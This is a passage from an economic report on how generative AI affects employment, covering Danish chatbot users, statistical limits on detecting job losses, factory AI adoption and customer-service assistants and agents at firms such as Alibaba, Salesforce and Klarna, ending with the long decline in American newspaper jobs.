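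Customer support staff described drafting replies with AI, checking the replies it suggested and training the company's chatbot with answers from resolved cases. Journalists described using AI to outline articles and summarise interviews, then checking the facts in its output. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new work because of AI, including 10 per cent of the teachers who did not use one, mostly because their students used chatbots.

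These tasks are new to the people who do them but do not amount to new jobs. In the task model, new tasks raise the demand for labour, but pay and hours had not risen for Danes who reported them. Some of the work may also be temporary, since fitting AI into an office is largely a one-off effort. Eighty-five per cent of users put the time they saved into other tasks, which may be why their hours did not fall.

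By December 2024, however, chatbot users' hours in their current occupation had risen by about 4 per cent of a full-time job relative to non-users, which means that more users had recently changed occupation. The change was clearest in IT support and absent in customer support, where staff usually have to work with the company's own systems. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but people who had just changed occupation may also have had more reason to use a chatbot.

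### What a null result can rule out

When a study finds no effect, AI may have eliminated few jobs, or the study may have been too imprecise to tell. Meng and Chen tried to work out which is true of the American research by comparing its employment estimates with an extreme case they call full conversion, in which employers cut an hour of employment for every hour AI saves.

Americans report spending 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI, and saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours by doing so. If employers used all of the saved time to employ fewer people, employment would be 1.4 to 2.2 per cent lower than otherwise, a difference of 2.3 to 3.6 million jobs at the current level of American employment. A loss that large could still be hard to detect, because researchers can only compare occupations that use AI more with occupations that use it less.

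Meng and Chen assume that

change in an occupation's employment = −q × share of its working time spent using AI,

where the change is in logarithms, which are close to percentages when changes are small. The number q is the loss of employment for each unit of time spent with AI. Workers save about 0.36 of an hour for each hour they use AI, so full conversion means that q is 0.36. Suppose workers in one occupation use AI for 15 per cent of their time and workers in another for 3 per cent. Full conversion would cut employment by about 5.4 per cent in the first and 1.1 per cent in the second, leaving a gap of 4.3 per cent.

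They then repeated a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, using data from the government's monthly household survey up to early 2026. Employment had grown about 1.3 per cent more in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, but the margin of error ran from a 5.0 per cent loss to a 7.6 per cent gain. A 5.0 per cent loss corresponds to a q of 0.39, slightly more than full conversion requires. The survey is therefore consistent both with employers having turned all of the saved time into job cuts and with AI having created jobs.

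A second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, was even further from excluding full conversion, with a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. The Budget Lab result was so close to the boundary that one version excluded full conversion until Meng and Chen increased the number of random simulations behind it from 499 to nearly 2 million.

These limits depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to check. Meng and Chen assume that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score and that q is the same everywhere. If AI time were more concentrated in the exposed occupations, by about 10 per cent in the Budget Lab case, the same data would rule out full conversion. Meng and Chen also made several of their choices after seeing the results. Full conversion is only a benchmark, since employers can use saved time to produce more, as most of the Danish workers said they did.

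Unemployment figures are even less informative. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but its test could detect only a difference of at least about one percentage point. People who lose a job usually find another or stop looking, and young people who don't get hired may never count as unemployed. Under Meng and Chen's assumptions, only about 3 per cent of the people whose jobs had disappeared since late 2022 would have been unemployed in an average month.

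The same reasoning applies to the Danish results. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their hours. The study can rule out effects above 2 per cent, so it should have detected a pay rise if employers had passed on the full saving. Its limit on job losses is weaker. Encouragement raised the share of workers using chatbots by about 35 percentage points, so a 3 per cent saving for each extra user comes to about 1 per cent of a workplace's hours. The study could not have distinguished a cut of that size from no change. The limit is tighter for young workers. Meng and Chen calculate that, if all the losses fell on 22–25-year-olds, employers turned at most about a third of the saved time into job cuts.

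### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give, and has tracked AI as a reason since 2023. In 2025, employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of about 1.2 million announced cuts, or less than 5 per cent. For comparison, private employers eliminate more than 7 million jobs in an ordinary quarter.

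Challenger's figures count planned gross job losses, which a company may carry out slowly or abandon. They also miss reduced hiring, the main change in the ADP data. An employer that used to recruit 50 graduates a year and now recruits 30 has no job cuts to announce. The figures could therefore stay low even if AI were greatly reducing young people's employment.

Critics also suspect that the figures are too high because of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that its sales are weak or that it hired too many people in 2021. A company may also dismiss people to pay for data centres and chips, in which case AI is a cause of the cuts even though no software has taken over the work. However, a company that fears a public backlash has a reason not to mention AI, so the figures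 could also be too low.

Independent records give the claims only limited support. In the ADP data, the rate at which young people in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs did not rise, and Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not shed staff faster than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one contrary study, by Hyman and colleagues (2026), which found suggestive evidence in California unemployment insurance claims of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. To check a company's explanation, a researcher would need to know which tasks the dismissed workers did, whether software now does them, and whether the company later hired people to do them again.

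## AI in factories

Factories were using AI before ChatGPT, mostly to process images, sensor readings and orders. Evidence on office chatbots is therefore a poor guide to AI's effects in factories.

### What AI adds to a factory

A conventional robot repeats programmed movements and may drop or damage a part that arrives at the wrong angle. AI software learns from data, so it can handle work that varies from one item to the next. In visual inspection, a camera photographs each product, and software trained on earlier pictures identifies the faulty ones. Predictive maintenance software uses readings such as a motor's vibration to estimate when the motor will fail, so that technicians can replace it before it stops the line. Scheduling software forecasts orders and plans which machine should make what. These uses affect inspectors, technicians and production planners more than the manual workers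 whom robots displaced.

AI visual inspection displaces inspectors, but predictive maintenance mainly keeps equipment running, so it could raise output while displacing few people. A plant that adopts both could end up with more staff or fewer.

Training visual inspection software is expensive, but the cost per item falls as a plant makes more of the same product. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore expect the software to suit high-volume plants. A job shop, which makes small batches to order, rarely has enough pictures of any one product to train it.

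AI can also control machinery. A reinforcement learning system tests slightly different settings on a production line and keeps those that work better, though the testing may reduce output at first. Several companies are developing humanoid robots, whose roughly human shape should let them work at stations designed for people. If they became cheap and reliable, they could take over tasks such as carrying parts between machines, which an arm bolted to the floor cannot do.

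A successful pilot shows that a robot can do a task, but not that it can do the task more cheaply than a person over many shifts. To account for this difference, McElheran and colleagues counted a plant as a user of a specific AI technology, such as machine vision or AI-enabled robots, only if the technology was part of regular production and not just being tested.

### How many factories use AI

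By that measure, 12.6 per cent of American plants used at least one of these technologies in 2021, and the technologies covered only 2.3 per cent of production on average. Adding broader uses, such as AI in maintenance or sales forecasting software, raises the share to 22.8 per cent. Predictive analytics, which makes forecasts with statistical models that do not learn on their own, was used by 65 per cent. When the Census Bureau asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 43 per cent named cost, 28 per cent saw no use for it in their business, and 12 per cent lacked the expertise.

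More recent figures cover AI of every kind, including chatbots. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in some part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32 per cent of workers, because large firms use AI more. Manufacturing ranked in the lower half of industries for AI use, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026), an article on Digit Software's analysis of Census Bureau data, puts the share of factories using AI at about 13 per cent.

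The 2021 survey probably prompted more managers to report some AI because it listed specific uses and technologies, while the newer survey asks a general question about the previous two weeks. The newer survey's lower figure therefore does not mean that factories have given up AI since 2021. The claim that use has quadrupled also needs caution because, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. A furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements might have answered no before the change and yes after it.

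The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that the world's factories had 5 million robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. It also reports that factories installed over 600,000 robots that year.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
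| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

Robot installations in the European Union fell by 11 per cent, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026). In China, electronics factories bought the most robots, and carmakers bought 38 per cent more than the year before, according to *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (Xinhua, 2026). The IFR expects labour shortages to keep Chinese demand growing. A robot that fills a vacancy displaces nobody directly, but the IFR represents the robot industry and has an interest in attributing demand to labour shortages.

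These totals do not distinguish conventional robots from humanoids or robots that learn. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards robots and other physical uses, but most of the growth in installations so far could come from ordinary welding and handling machines.

### What happened at American plants that adopted AI

McElheran and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how AI affects factories. They worked with the Census Bureau to add AI questions to a compulsory survey of plant managers, then matched the 2021 answers from about 28,500 plants to records of output, staff and equipment. They also used records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms for 2012 and 2017, with growth figures up to 2021. They scored each business on how much AI it used, and the results below describe the effect of raising that score by one standard deviation.

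| Comparison | Result for one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Similar plants, 2021 | Productivity 1.3% lower |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise, 2021 | Productivity 44% lower, employment 43% lower |
| The same firms, 2012 and 2017 | Sales 2.6% lower, productivity 1.9% lower |
| Firms that survived from 2017 to 2021 | Employment growth 0.8% higher, sales growth 0.5% higher |

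Productivity here means output for a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs. In a simple comparison, plants that used more AI produced more, but they were also larger and better equipped. The advantage disappeared when McElheran and colleagues adjusted for size and industry, and became a small disadvantage when they also adjusted for the plants' management, age and equipment.

#### Why one estimate is so large

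Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the harm AI does. To get around this, McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. They reasoned that AI expertise affects whether a plant adopts AI but otherwise has little to do with how well the plant makes its products.

Plants without the obstacle had AI scores 0.083 standard deviations higher, and their output per worker was lower by 0.064 in logarithms, or about 6 per cent. If AI explains the whole difference, then

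effect of one standard deviation = −0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77,

which is a fall of about 54 per cent in output per worker. Taking equipment into account reduces the loss to 44 per cent.

Dividing by 0.083 multiplies the gap between the two groups by about 12, including any part of it that AI did not cause. For example, managers who complain about missing expertise may have thought harder about new technology, and may run better plants for that reason. McElheran and colleagues tested for this by looking at job shops and at firms with a single plant, where expertise made no clear difference to AI use. If expertise affected productivity in some other way, a productivity gap should have appeared there too, but the gaps they found were small and statistically insignificant. The test supports their method but does not prove that it works for the other plants.

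The 44 per cent loss applies to the plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3 per cent of the sample. These plants were much less likely than average to keep most of their information in digital form. Plants that were better prepared probably lost less, and the paper does not present 44 per cent as the typical loss from adopting AI.

#### Jobs

The estimated 43 per cent fall in employment applies to the same small group, with a plausible range of about 8 to 64 per cent. These plants also bought more robots and held more half-finished goods, which suggests that they were reorganising production and not just adding software. The robots may therefore have caused some of the job losses.

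The later gain is smaller but covers a broader group. Firms in the second set of data had 344 employees on average, so 0.8 per cent more growth over four years comes to about three extra jobs per firm. Manufacturing employment as a whole fell by 1.5 per cent over the same period.

McElheran and colleagues call this pattern of early losses and later growth a J-curve, after its shape on a graph. They observed both parts of the curve for productivity in the same set of firms. Their evidence of early job cuts, however, comes from plants in 2021, while their evidence of later job growth comes from firms after 2017, so it does not show that the businesses that cut jobs later added them back. The growth figures also leave out firms that closed, and the researchers warn that the long-term results may look better than they should. They could not see which workers lost their jobs or what happened to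 them, and they draw no conclusion about net job loss in the economy.

#### Older plants

The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, a large group, since the average plant was 29 years old. By the expertise method, productivity fell by 68 per cent more at these plants than at younger ones. There was no clear effect on productivity at the younger plants. Employment and wages also fell more at older plants, though the evidence for the extra fall in employment is weaker.

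One reason seems to be that older plants dropped useful working practices. Many American factories use versions of "lean" production, developed at Toyota, in which workers look for problems and help solve them. In one car factory that McElheran and colleagues cite, workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve the line. At older plants that adopted AI, fewer front-line workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that the loss of such practices accounts for about half the fall in productivity, or nearer a third if both effects are measured in logarithms.

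This is an unusual kind of so-so automation, because the plant also loses knowledge that its workers used to supply. Some plants might avoid the loss by keeping those practices when they install the software, but McElheran and colleagues did not test this.

McElheran and colleagues note that other studies have found conflicting short-term effects of AI on productivity. This is true both of studies based on government surveys and of those that use job advertisements to identify large companies that adopt AI. Their own data on AI use all date from 2021 or earlier, before companies released today's language models and agents.

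### Factory employment since 2025

American manufacturers cut jobs throughout 2025, for a net loss of 93,000, or about 0.7 per cent, by December, according to the Economic Policy Institute's table *Cumulative change in manufacturing employment since January 2025*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a gain of 101,000 between December 2025 and October 2026, and manufacturers added another 13,000 in November (Smith, *November Jobs Report*, 2026), bringing the total to 12.7 million (Wolf Street, *Where Are the Jobs?*, 2026).

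The recovery may be weaker than it appears in these figures. BLS's preliminary revision, based on more complete records, would lower the March 2026 total by 67,000, but the revision will not be final until February 2027. Because it covers a full year, it could deepen the 2025 fall as well as reduce the later gain. The economist Menzie Chinn, in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (2026), notes that ADP's payroll figures for manufacturing are essentially flat. Even in the official figures, he finds very little recovery among production workers, so much of the gain must have gone to other staff, such as managers and engineers.

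Neither the fall nor the recovery can be attributed to AI adoption from these totals, because several other things were changing:

- Tariffs, which the United States raised sharply in 2025, protect some factories from imports but make steel and parts more expensive for others.
- High interest rates discourage people and firms from buying cars and machinery on credit.
- Demand from data centres has increased orders. Wolf Street, a financial blog, credits the AI building boom with much of the recovery.
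- Offshoring moves production abroad, so American output falls along with jobs. Automation can cut jobs while output rises.

The job gains of October 2026 fit more than one of these explanations. Makers of computers and electronics added 7,000 jobs, and makers of machinery and of basic metals added 4,000 each. Data centres need all three products, but tariffs also protect metal producers. If data-centre construction is responsible, AI is creating factory jobs that depend on continued investment in chips and buildings, whatever its effect on jobs in the factories that use it.

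AI's effect on factory employment could easily be hidden in such totals. Suppose the plants that use AI employ 13 per cent of factory workers and cut 5 per cent of their staff because of it. Manufacturing would lose 0.65 per cent of its jobs, or about 83,000, nearly as many as it lost in 2025. A gain of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

### How far the robot evidence applies

Some findings about robots probably apply to factory AI. Firms that bought robots usually grew, partly by taking customers from their rivals, so manufacturing could lose jobs overall even though firms that use AI grow faster. Studies of robots also found large differences between workers at the same firm, which McElheran and colleagues could not examine for AI.

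Estimates of jobs lost per robot do not carry over to AI, because they measure what happened when machines took over tasks such as welding, while AI often changes who plans, checks and maintains the work. AI software is also harder to count than robots, and a plant may have AI inside equipment it bought for another reason. But where AI leads a plant to buy more robots, those estimates are directly relevant.

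Much factory work still involves handling objects, which is why assemblers have a low exposure score. Adoption is limited partly by what AI can do, and partly because many managers who could use it find it too expensive. Cheaper software would mainly bring AI inspection, maintenance and planning to smaller plants. Cheap robots that learn new physical tasks would affect many more jobs, including assembly work that has not been automated with conventional robots.

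## AI in customer service

Customer service representatives answer questions, handle complaints and update orders or accounts, mostly by phone or online chat. Nearly all of this work consists of language and computer records, so AI can do much more of it than of factory work. Companies also record the conversations, which gives developers examples for training AI and lets economists measure each worker's output.

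### Assistants that suggest replies

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) reports on one of the earliest large trials, at an American company that sells business software. The study covered 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small American firms with problems such as payroll and lost passwords in chats that averaged about 40 minutes. The AI assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT language models, followed each chat and suggested replies and technical documents, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Its developers trained it on past chats, marking those of the best workers so that it could pass on their methods.

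The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It had a limited number of licences and only two people to run the training sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison between workers with and without the assistant. Access raised the problems a worker solved per hour by 15 per cent, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Chats became shorter and workers handled more of them at once, while customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed.

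Most of the gain went to beginners and weaker performers. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36 per cent more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth and people with more than a year in the job solved no more than before. The best workers' chats became slightly worse, perhaps because accepting a suggestion was easier than thinking of a better reply. New workers with the assistant were as productive after two months as those without it were after more than six. Workers also seem to have learned from the assistant, since people who had used it for a few months worked faster than before even when it broke down.

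Among workers with less than six months in the job, the rate of leaving also fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trust this result less than the others, because managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay. Managers' choices could have affected the productivity results too. A pilot that assigned about 50 workers at random also suggested that the assistant raised productivity, but the records did not identify the control group, so the researchers compared the 22 people who got the assistant with their other colleagues.

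The researchers roughly estimate that the company could have answered the same number of questions with 12 per cent fewer hours. They do not know whether it did, because they had no data on its pay or its demand for staff. They also studied only one firm, which had a stable product, and a language model from before ChatGPT.

A newer assistant produced much smaller gains at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. It suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. In January and February 2024 Alibaba gave it to about half of 5,940 recently hired support workers, chosen at random. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that access shortened chats by 1.1 per cent, or about 5 seconds, and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not change how often customers came back with the same problem.

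Workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, which partly explains the small effect. Even in those chats, the suggestions cut the length by only about 4 per cent. Alibaba's chats lasted under eight minutes and followed standard procedures, which left less for an assistant to improve. The weakest performers again gained most. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers contacted customer service again, apparently because the assistant disrupted how these workers switched between simultaneous chats.

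Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a year-long experiment with 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Ni and colleagues report that AI suggestions made replies faster and customers more positive, but that the effects varied with what the customer wanted and whether they had already dealt with a chatbot.

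### AI that answers customers itself

When AI only assists, a worker still approves every reply. Companies can save more labour if AI finishes a conversation alone, and Alibaba tested this in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 302 of 647 support workers, chosen at random, supervised an AI agent. The agent took only standard questions, which made up 5.8 per cent of chats, and the workers handled the rest themselves. They could take over from the AI at any time, and software alerted them when the AI couldn't solve a problem or a customer became upset. The table compares the AI's 11,069 chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

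| How the chat went | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

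When the AI worked alone, it seems to have solved customers' problems, since they came back no more often than usual, but they liked the service less. Workers who took over after an alert about an upset customer sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers, perhaps because they thought it was too late to satisfy the customer. The chats chosen for comparison may have had calmer customers, so the table could exaggerate the harm in these cases.

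At these rates, the AI finished only about 2 in every 100 chats on its own. Across all chats, average length fell 3.2 per cent and quality did not clearly change. Some of the benefit came in chats the AI was not involved in. Workers had more attention for these, finished them 1.8 per cent faster and received slightly better ratings.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the technology company T-Tech that took over far more of the work. It was trained on logs of what support staff clicked and typed while handling tasks such as credit requests and account checks. Staff then approved or corrected the steps it proposed, and a second model was trained on their corrections to estimate how likely a step was to be right. If that estimate was too low, a person took over.

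In a test with about 15,000 customers in each group, the system completed 45 per cent of support sessions without human help, including sessions that ended because the customer stopped replying. Staff time per customer fell by 39 per cent, from 227 to 139 seconds, with no clear change in the quality of the answers. In a separate test against an older chatbot with scripted steps, the system saved 16 per cent of staff time, so the labour a new AI saves depends heavily on how much work simpler software already does.

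Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, tested its AI agents against earlier versions. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that the new agent for card deliveries raised the share of cases resolved without a person by 29 percentage points. Its satisfaction score rose by 37 points but remained 10 points below that of expert staff. The gap between AI and expert staff was larger in debt management, the hardest area. Staff receive the cases that the AI could not handle, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise its AI's score just by passing frustrated customers to people.

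Employees of T-Tech and Nubank wrote these two reports about their own systems, and companies have little reason to publish tests that failed. Outside researchers found that AI was clearly weaker at work that depends on persuasion. In *Better than Human?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared AI and human callers who asked borrowers to repay overdue loans, and the AI was substantially less effective. Human callers could make up much of the difference by taking over after six days, but a year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment. The AI callers date from 2024 or earlier, and newer voice systems may do better.

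### Counting customer service jobs

The United States had 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8 per cent, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data reported in Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show*. The bureau had listed representatives among 18 "artificial intelligence related occupations". Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported that the 18 occupations have about 10 million jobs in total.

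| Group | Change in jobs, May 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −4.8% |
| The 18 listed occupations without medical secretaries | −1.6% |
| All 18 listed occupations | −0.2% |
| All occupations | +0.8% |

The growing health sector is hiring medical secretaries, which hides the losses among the other 17 occupations. The Daily Herald reported that those 17 had also shrunk by 1.6 per cent the year before. Customer service representatives account for most of the latest fall. If the 17 occupations had roughly 9 million jobs, they lost about 145,000, including 130,000 representatives' jobs.

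The list is also an odd sample of the work AI could do, since it includes fashion models and several kinds of sales representative but no programmers. The bureau has since published a broader classification that puts 206 occupations, including customer service, in its highest exposure group, according to TechInformed.

The same survey had counted about 2.9 million representatives in both May 2019 and May 2023. The number then fell to about 2.7 million in 2024 and 2.6 million in 2025, a loss of nearly a tenth in two years. The survey pools about three years of employers' answers, which smooths out sudden changes and makes them hard to date. The timing fits the spread of AI, but hiring was also slowing across the economy, and not all of the automation is new. The bureau's occupational handbook, as quoted in Contact Center Pipeline (2025), mentions self-service systems and projects that demand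 will fall, especially in shops, as representatives' tasks "continue to be automated".

The number of customer service representatives has already fallen below the level that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected for 2034. The bureau expected a fall of about 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, from 2,814,000 representatives. Wagedex's *Career Outlook* reproduces this starting figure, which is higher than the survey's. Lewis, in *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, gives the projected number for 2034 as 2,673,300. The next edition of the projections, in the bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*, puts the 2025 number at 2,666,000. It projects a further fall of 5.3 per cent by 2035, while total employment grows by 3.5 per cent.

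Lewis, writing for a company that sells voice AI, also reports that 218,000 jobs disappeared in one year. That number appears to mix two different counts, subtracting the survey's 2025 figure from the projections' 2024 figure. Within each source, the loss was 130,000 in the survey and 148,000 in the projections, though the projections figure could partly reflect revisions between editions.

#### Younger and older representatives

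The fall has been concentrated among young people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes monthly figures from ADP, the payroll company whose records showed a shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations. As of October 2026, employment of representatives aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30 had dropped noticeably since ChatGPT's release, while employment had grown in every older group. The figures cover a fixed set of about 25,000 firms, so if one of them hands its call centre to a contractor outside the set, those jobs drop out of the figures even though the work continues.

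Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found a similar pattern in the government's household survey up to June 2026. They scored every occupation from 0 to 100 for its exposure to successive generations of AI, from the time before chatbots to today's agents. In occupations where the score rose by 12 points more than in others, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent more over three years, while total employment did not clearly change. Most of this fall came from office work, particularly customer service, and little came from programming.

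Young people without a degree accounted for most of the decline. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer newcomers and did not dismiss many people. Dominski and colleagues found no such decline when they repeated the comparison for 2017 to 2022. Their strictest adjustment for remote work removed up to half of the decline. They do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI.

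Employers also seem to want fewer representatives. Job advertisements for customer service were roughly 10 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements for all jobs were above it, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*. Pay growth had stalled since May 2025, whereas a shortage of applicants would normally push pay up. In Denmark, by contrast, chatbots had not significantly affected the pay or total employment of support staff by the end of 2024.

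#### Call centres in the Philippines

Some American jobs may have moved abroad. Call-centre employment in the Philippines grew every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). The number comes from an association for the wider outsourcing industry, so it may include IT and back-office staff.

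Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, argues that AI makes calls cheaper, so companies buy more of them. If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, he would expect to see it first in the Philippines and India, where unemployment has fallen. However, much of the growth in Philippine call centres came before AI could handle customers alone. Low pay may also protect these jobs. Rogelberg puts Filipino call-centre workers' pay at $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an American average of about $2,866. In the task model, a company saves most by automating the work of its most expensive employees, so AI could be replacing Americans while Philippine call centres keep growing.

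AI may also make it easier to move customer service work abroad. At the software company, the assistant made workers' English more natural, with the largest improvement in the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington told Rogelberg that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. If a representative in Ohio loses work to someone in Manila who uses an AI assistant, American statistics show the same loss as if a chatbot had replaced the representative.

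### What companies have reported

Salesforce, an American software company, has given one of the largest figures for jobs replaced by AI. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that AI agents and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. If the total number of conversations had not changed, the average per employee fell from about 333 to 300, so the conversations left to people were probably somewhat harder.

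The 4,000 jobs are a gross loss in one department. Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* puts the company's workforce in January 2025 at 76,400, so the loss equals about 5 per cent of it. According to VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025), Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of people to other departments and no longer replaced support engineers who left. The transfers account for only a small part of the 4,000, and Salesforce did not say in that statement how many of the rest had resigned and how many it had dismissed.

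Salesforce later said it was adding thousands of jobs in sales and other professional roles. But AlgeriaTech reports further cuts in 2026, including fewer than 1,000 jobs in February and a round in August that reached engineers. Some of the February cuts were in the team behind Agentforce, the company's AI agent product. These announcements do not show the net change in jobs across the company. Salesforce also sells Agentforce to other companies, so it benefits from telling customers how much labour the product saves.

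The Swedish payments company Klarna is the usual example of a reversal. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The figure of 700 referred to workload, not dismissals, and outside contractors employed most of Klarna's support workers. Klarna's own workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024, but that fall is a poor check on the claim because it excludes the contractors' staff and includes the effect of a company-wide hiring freeze.

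In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the AI assistant. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia went further in August 2025, when it withdrew 45 redundancies it had announced after introducing a voice bot. The bank's union said calls had been increasing. Such reversals attract more attention than companies leaving vacancies unfilled, so well-known cases can't show how often employers regret replacing people.

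### From output per worker to jobs

A trial measures how much faster people work, which is only one of the things that determine how many of them a company employs:

workers needed = contacts from customers × share that people handle × time per contact ÷ working time per person.

The next table applies this to an invented call centre with 1,000 workers. The 15 and 45 per cent gains come from the software company and T-Tech, and the other changes are assumptions.

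| Change | Workers at home | Workers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| An assistant raises output per hour by 15% | 870 | 0 |
| The same assistant, and customers make 15% more contacts | 1,000 | 0 |
| AI settles 45% of contacts alone | 550 | 0 |
| AI settles 45% alone, and the rest take 20% longer | 660 | 0 |
| An assistant raises output by 15%, and a third of the work moves abroad | 580 | 290 |

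**Call volume.** Support is usually free, but customers often have to wait for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that some people now avoid contacting a company because of long waits and poor service, so better service could bring in more calls. Contacts seem less likely to grow the way sales of cloth and cars once did, because most people call only when something has gone wrong, and companies have a reason to fix those faults.

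**Self-service.** Phone menus and other so-so technologies had taken over some customer service work before generative AI arrived. When an AI agent replaces a phone menu, no worker loses a task, because a machine was already doing it. Better self-service may create work for people if it encourages customers to ask about things they would otherwise have ignored.

**Turnover.** Call centres can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 per cent of contact-centre workers leave their jobs each year. At that rate, a team of 9,000 that hired nobody would lose about 4,100 people in eight months, slightly more than Salesforce's reduction of about 4,000. However, support engineers at a software company probably leave less often than contact-centre workers.

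The same thing could have happened nationally. According to Wagedex, the government projected about 341,700 openings for representatives each year from 2024 to 2034, even though it expected the occupation to shrink. Nearly all of these openings would come from people leaving the occupation. Employers could have removed 130,000 jobs in a year by leaving about four in ten openings unfilled.

This kind of adjustment spares most people who already have the job, unlike the dial exchanges that replaced telephone operators overnight. It mainly hurts people who would have applied, often young people without a degree. AI assistants might change that if they make the work more pleasant. New workers at the software company became less likely to quit. If this happened widely, fewer jobs would fall vacant, and employers would have to dismiss more people to cut the same number of jobs.

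## AI and newsroom jobs

News organisations were shrinking long before AI could write a usable article, so a fall in the number of journalists since 2022 is poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs unless it departs from the earlier trend.

### The decline before generative AI

American newspaper jobs fell 82 per cent, from more than 450,000 in 1990 to 78,800 in December 2025, according to *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* in the newsletter reportearth (2026). The next table uses a yearly series, *Employment for Information* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. That series also counts self-employed people and starts from a higher figure.

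| Year | Jobs at newspaper publishers | Average yearly change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 490,600 | |
| 2000 | 459,000 | −0.7% |
| 2012 | 241,400 | −5.2% |
| 2022 | 106,000 | −7.9% |
| 2025 | 82,200 | −8.1% |

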